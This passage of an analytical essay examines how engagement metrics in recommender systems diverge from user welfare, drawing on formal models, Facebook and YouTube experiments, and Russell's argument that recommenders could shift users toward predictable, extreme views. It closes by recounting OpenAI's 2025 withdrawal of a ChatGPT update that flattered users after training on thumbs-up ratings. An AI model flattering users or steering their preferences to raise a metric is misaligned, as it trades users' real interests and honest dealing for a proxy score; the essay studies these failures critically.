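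Their model also gives a reason for revising metrics. Designers can keep improving people's lives by regularly switching the proxy to whatever people currently care about most, provided the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often they revise the proxy. Facebook took almost three years to remove the extra weight on angry reactions, while its system reranked feeds constantly. Designers also have to know what people currently lack, which in this example is the attribute hardest to measure.

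### Impulsive and reflective preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a more generous assumption, that the platform only wants to make its users happy. The platform still goes wrong because it sees only what users do. The paper compares it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad.

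In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's judgement counts as the user's welfare. The user watches one item after another. After each, the reflective side wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user may still not stop. With probability p, the impulsive side moves on to the next item before the reflective side can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. Each wanted item is worth v on average, and W is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the same time. This gives:

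items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the items the user wants, and the part with p covers those the user merely fails to resist. If expected welfare is negative, the user's reflective side doesn't open the app. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
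| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

If sessions lengthen from five items to nine, the platform can't tell from their length whether welfare has risen to 18 or fallen to 6. An A/B test would show the same increase in session length in both cases. As the content gets harder to stop watching, engagement keeps rising until the visit is worth nothing to the user, who then quits. This may be why some people who announce that they are deleting their accounts were among the platform's heaviest users.

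Content that is harder to resist may also be better. If v rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, with q still at 0.8, engagement rises throughout, reaching about 20 items per session. Welfare rises only until sessions reach about 6 items, then falls to zero at about 20.

Engagement can be a poor measure of welfare even when nobody acts on impulse, if some items hold people's interest longer than others but give them less value each time. The ten-minute bow-tie video that Cristos Goodrow preferred to the one-minute lesson may be an example. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare when nothing on the platform is very hard to resist and all the items have similar value.

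Defenders of engagement ranking point instead to whether users come back. *Ranking by Engagement*, by Tom Cunningham, notes that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more over the long run than people with chronological ones. Jonathan Stray told Tech Policy Press that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. In the model this is exactly right, because users return only if a visit is worth more than nothing. But the user whose welfare is 1 returns just as the user whose welfare is 18 does, so retention would reveal a fall in welfare to zero or below, but not a large fall that left it positive.

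Researchers studying Netflix are similarly cautious. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) measures how much engagement the recommendations add. It accepts that higher retention should reflect greater welfare, but makes no precise claim about welfare because different mechanisms could explain the same choices. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) models one such mechanism, in which recommending a title adds a bonus to its appeal. Some of the extra viewing comes from people who would have watched nothing without the bonus, because no title appealed to them enough. Those people gain if the bonus represents time saved on searching, but they may not if it only pushes them to watch.

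Surveys can separate the cases. A platform could compare how people rate sessions of different lengths. If ratings rise with length and then fall, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. The platform could also ask how long people meant to stay, since the user in the third row, who watches nine items, wanted only five. Allcott and colleagues' estimate that self-control problems caused 31% of app use is a measure of this kind, but it covers only 2020. Nobody has repeated it as ranking improved, so it can't show whether the unwanted share has grown.

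### Facebook's most engaging posts

Two internal Facebook analyses, from 2019 and 2020, provide evidence about the top end of the scale, where these models predict problems. They found that content with high predicted engagement tended to be low quality, and that content with very wide reach tended to be rated "bad for the world". Cunningham and colleagues cite both analyses but don't report how large the differences were.

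These results are consistent with a goal that declines at the extreme, but both analyses compared different posts under one ranking and didn't vary how strongly Facebook optimized. A post with very wide reach is also shown to many people outside its intended audience, who may like it less for that reason alone.

Engagement and quality can also seem to conflict only because the feed has already dropped the worst posts. If half of 100 posts are engaging, half are good, and the two qualities are unrelated, there are 25 posts of each combination. A feed that drops only the 25 that are neither will show 50 engaging posts, half of them good, and 25 unengaging posts, all of them good. To avoid this distortion, a company has to rate the posts its feed rejected as well, or show some users a random selection.

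Lists of the most-viewed posts have similar limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that 60% to 80% of the posts and links in the top-20 lists that Facebook published in 2021 and 2022 failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the material was copied. The Integrity Institute's *Analyses of Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Reports* found little change in the third quarter of 2022, although Facebook considered that quarter's lists free of low-quality content. Twenty posts are a very small sample, and without a failure rate for ordinary posts, the lists can't show that the top ones were unusually bad.

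A better test changed the ranking itself. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments that Facebook's staff called "P(Bad for the World)". The staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then demoted those posts. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. Facebook approved a second version, which demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more of the objectionable content in people's feeds than the first version did, but it did not reduce how often people opened Facebook or how long they spent on it.

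If the two tests are comparable, Facebook could reduce bad posts somewhat without a measurable loss of visits, but reducing them further lowered visits. That would mean the last few visits gained under the old ranking came with many bad posts, which is consistent with diminishing returns. The comparison is loose, though, because the two versions differed in which posts they demoted as well as how strongly, and the sizes of the effects are not public. Facebook's spokesman said the company never decides on a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

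Other tests suggest the opposite. When YouTube gave its ranking model more capacity in 2019, engagement and survey satisfaction rose together. The comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds can't show how the gap changes as ranking gets stronger, because they test only full-strength ranking and almost no ranking. If users did best halfway between, an experiment with two groups would miss it.

### Reading the history as evidence

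Complaints grew as the platforms' predictions improved, and companies then changed their metrics, but other things changed over the same period, so better prediction may not explain the whole pattern. YouTube's audience moved to phones, and Facebook's users were posting less about their own lives before it adopted its meaningful social interactions metric. Creators learned what each ranking rewarded, so each new metric was applied to a different supply of videos and posts. Companies also set new growth targets, and American politics was growing more hostile for reasons that began before social media.

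The cases are also not a representative sample. Metrics that work well don't lead to leaks, lawsuits or blog posts explaining their replacement, so the public record contains mostly failures. It would look much the same even if failures were a small share of all the metrics platforms have used. And because the gap for clicks in 2011 and the gap for watch time in 2016 involve different metrics, the difference between them can't show a trend.

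No platform publishes a long record of satisfaction, measured with the same question throughout, alongside a measure of how strongly its system was optimizing. Outsiders have begun something similar. *What on social media is bad for the world?* reports a repeated survey of American adults, in which one in three had recently seen content they considered bad for the world. Facebook was the only social platform where such reports fell significantly from a year earlier. That fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gap must always widen, but a year is a short time, and the survey covers only bad experiences, not what people gained.

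A platform could test this more directly with an experiment than anyone could from historical evidence. It could randomly assign users to several groups, vary the engagement weights or the number of candidate items ranked for each group, and ask every group the same survey question for a year. The survey answers would have to be kept out of the ranking so that they remained an independent check. The experiment still would not show how creators respond when everyone's ranking changes.

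### Whether recommenders change their users

The discussion so far has assumed that users' preferences stay fixed. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system rewarded for clicks can also get more of them by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so moving people towards the extremes could increase clicks.

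The logic is sound if the system gets credit for later clicks. Suppose someone clicks on half of what a feed shows because the system can't predict their mood. Steering them towards a single subject loses 10 clicks at first, then raises the click rate to 90%. The system makes up the loss after another 25 recommendations and gains clicks from then on.

Most of the rankers that platforms have described predict a person's response to one item at a time, so training does not reward them for recommendations that cause that early loss. One exception is YouTube's experiments with reinforcement learning, which rewarded a recommendation partly for what the user did afterwards. Engineers could also produce the effect unintentionally by keeping whichever version of a ranking did best in a test of several months. Predictability alone does not make a person useful to the platform, since a person may predictably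 ignore everything.

Researchers have tested the idea mostly on simulated users. In 2022 Russell and three colleagues found that a recommender could still produce engagement without manipulating such users if its training penalized shifts in their preferences. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated designers who underestimate how quickly exposure changes what a user asks for. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, but the algorithm that did best on the measure scored only 986 on real satisfaction. The highest score among the candidates was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as a sign that the risk is possible. A simulation can show about that much, because the researchers decide how the users' tastes will change.

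Experiments on X and Douyin provide some evidence that ranking changes users. X users who switched on the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, and some of their political views shifted, but they did not become more partisan. Douyin users who went without personalization for four weeks used the app less afterwards. Neither experiment measured whether users became easier to predict, and Russell's specific claim remains untested on a real platform. Researchers could test it by checking whether the same model's errors shrink faster for people on a ranked feed than for people on an unranked one.

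Engagement can also rise because the system has learned more about users, without changing them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary digital wellbeing campaign altered what users saw. Their responses gave the recommender new information, and after the campaign it appears to have matched content to users better and raised engagement, the opposite of the campaign's aim. The paper leaves open whether users were worse off.

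### A comparison with ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company attributed the problem partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main training signal that limited flattery. People in A/B tests had seemed to like the update, while some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

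This resembles the two-score example, in which extra weight on one proxy crowds out the information in another. The parallel is loose because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish how much the ratings contributed. The ratings were also stated approval, closer to a survey answer than to viewing time, so asking people what they like did not prevent the failure.
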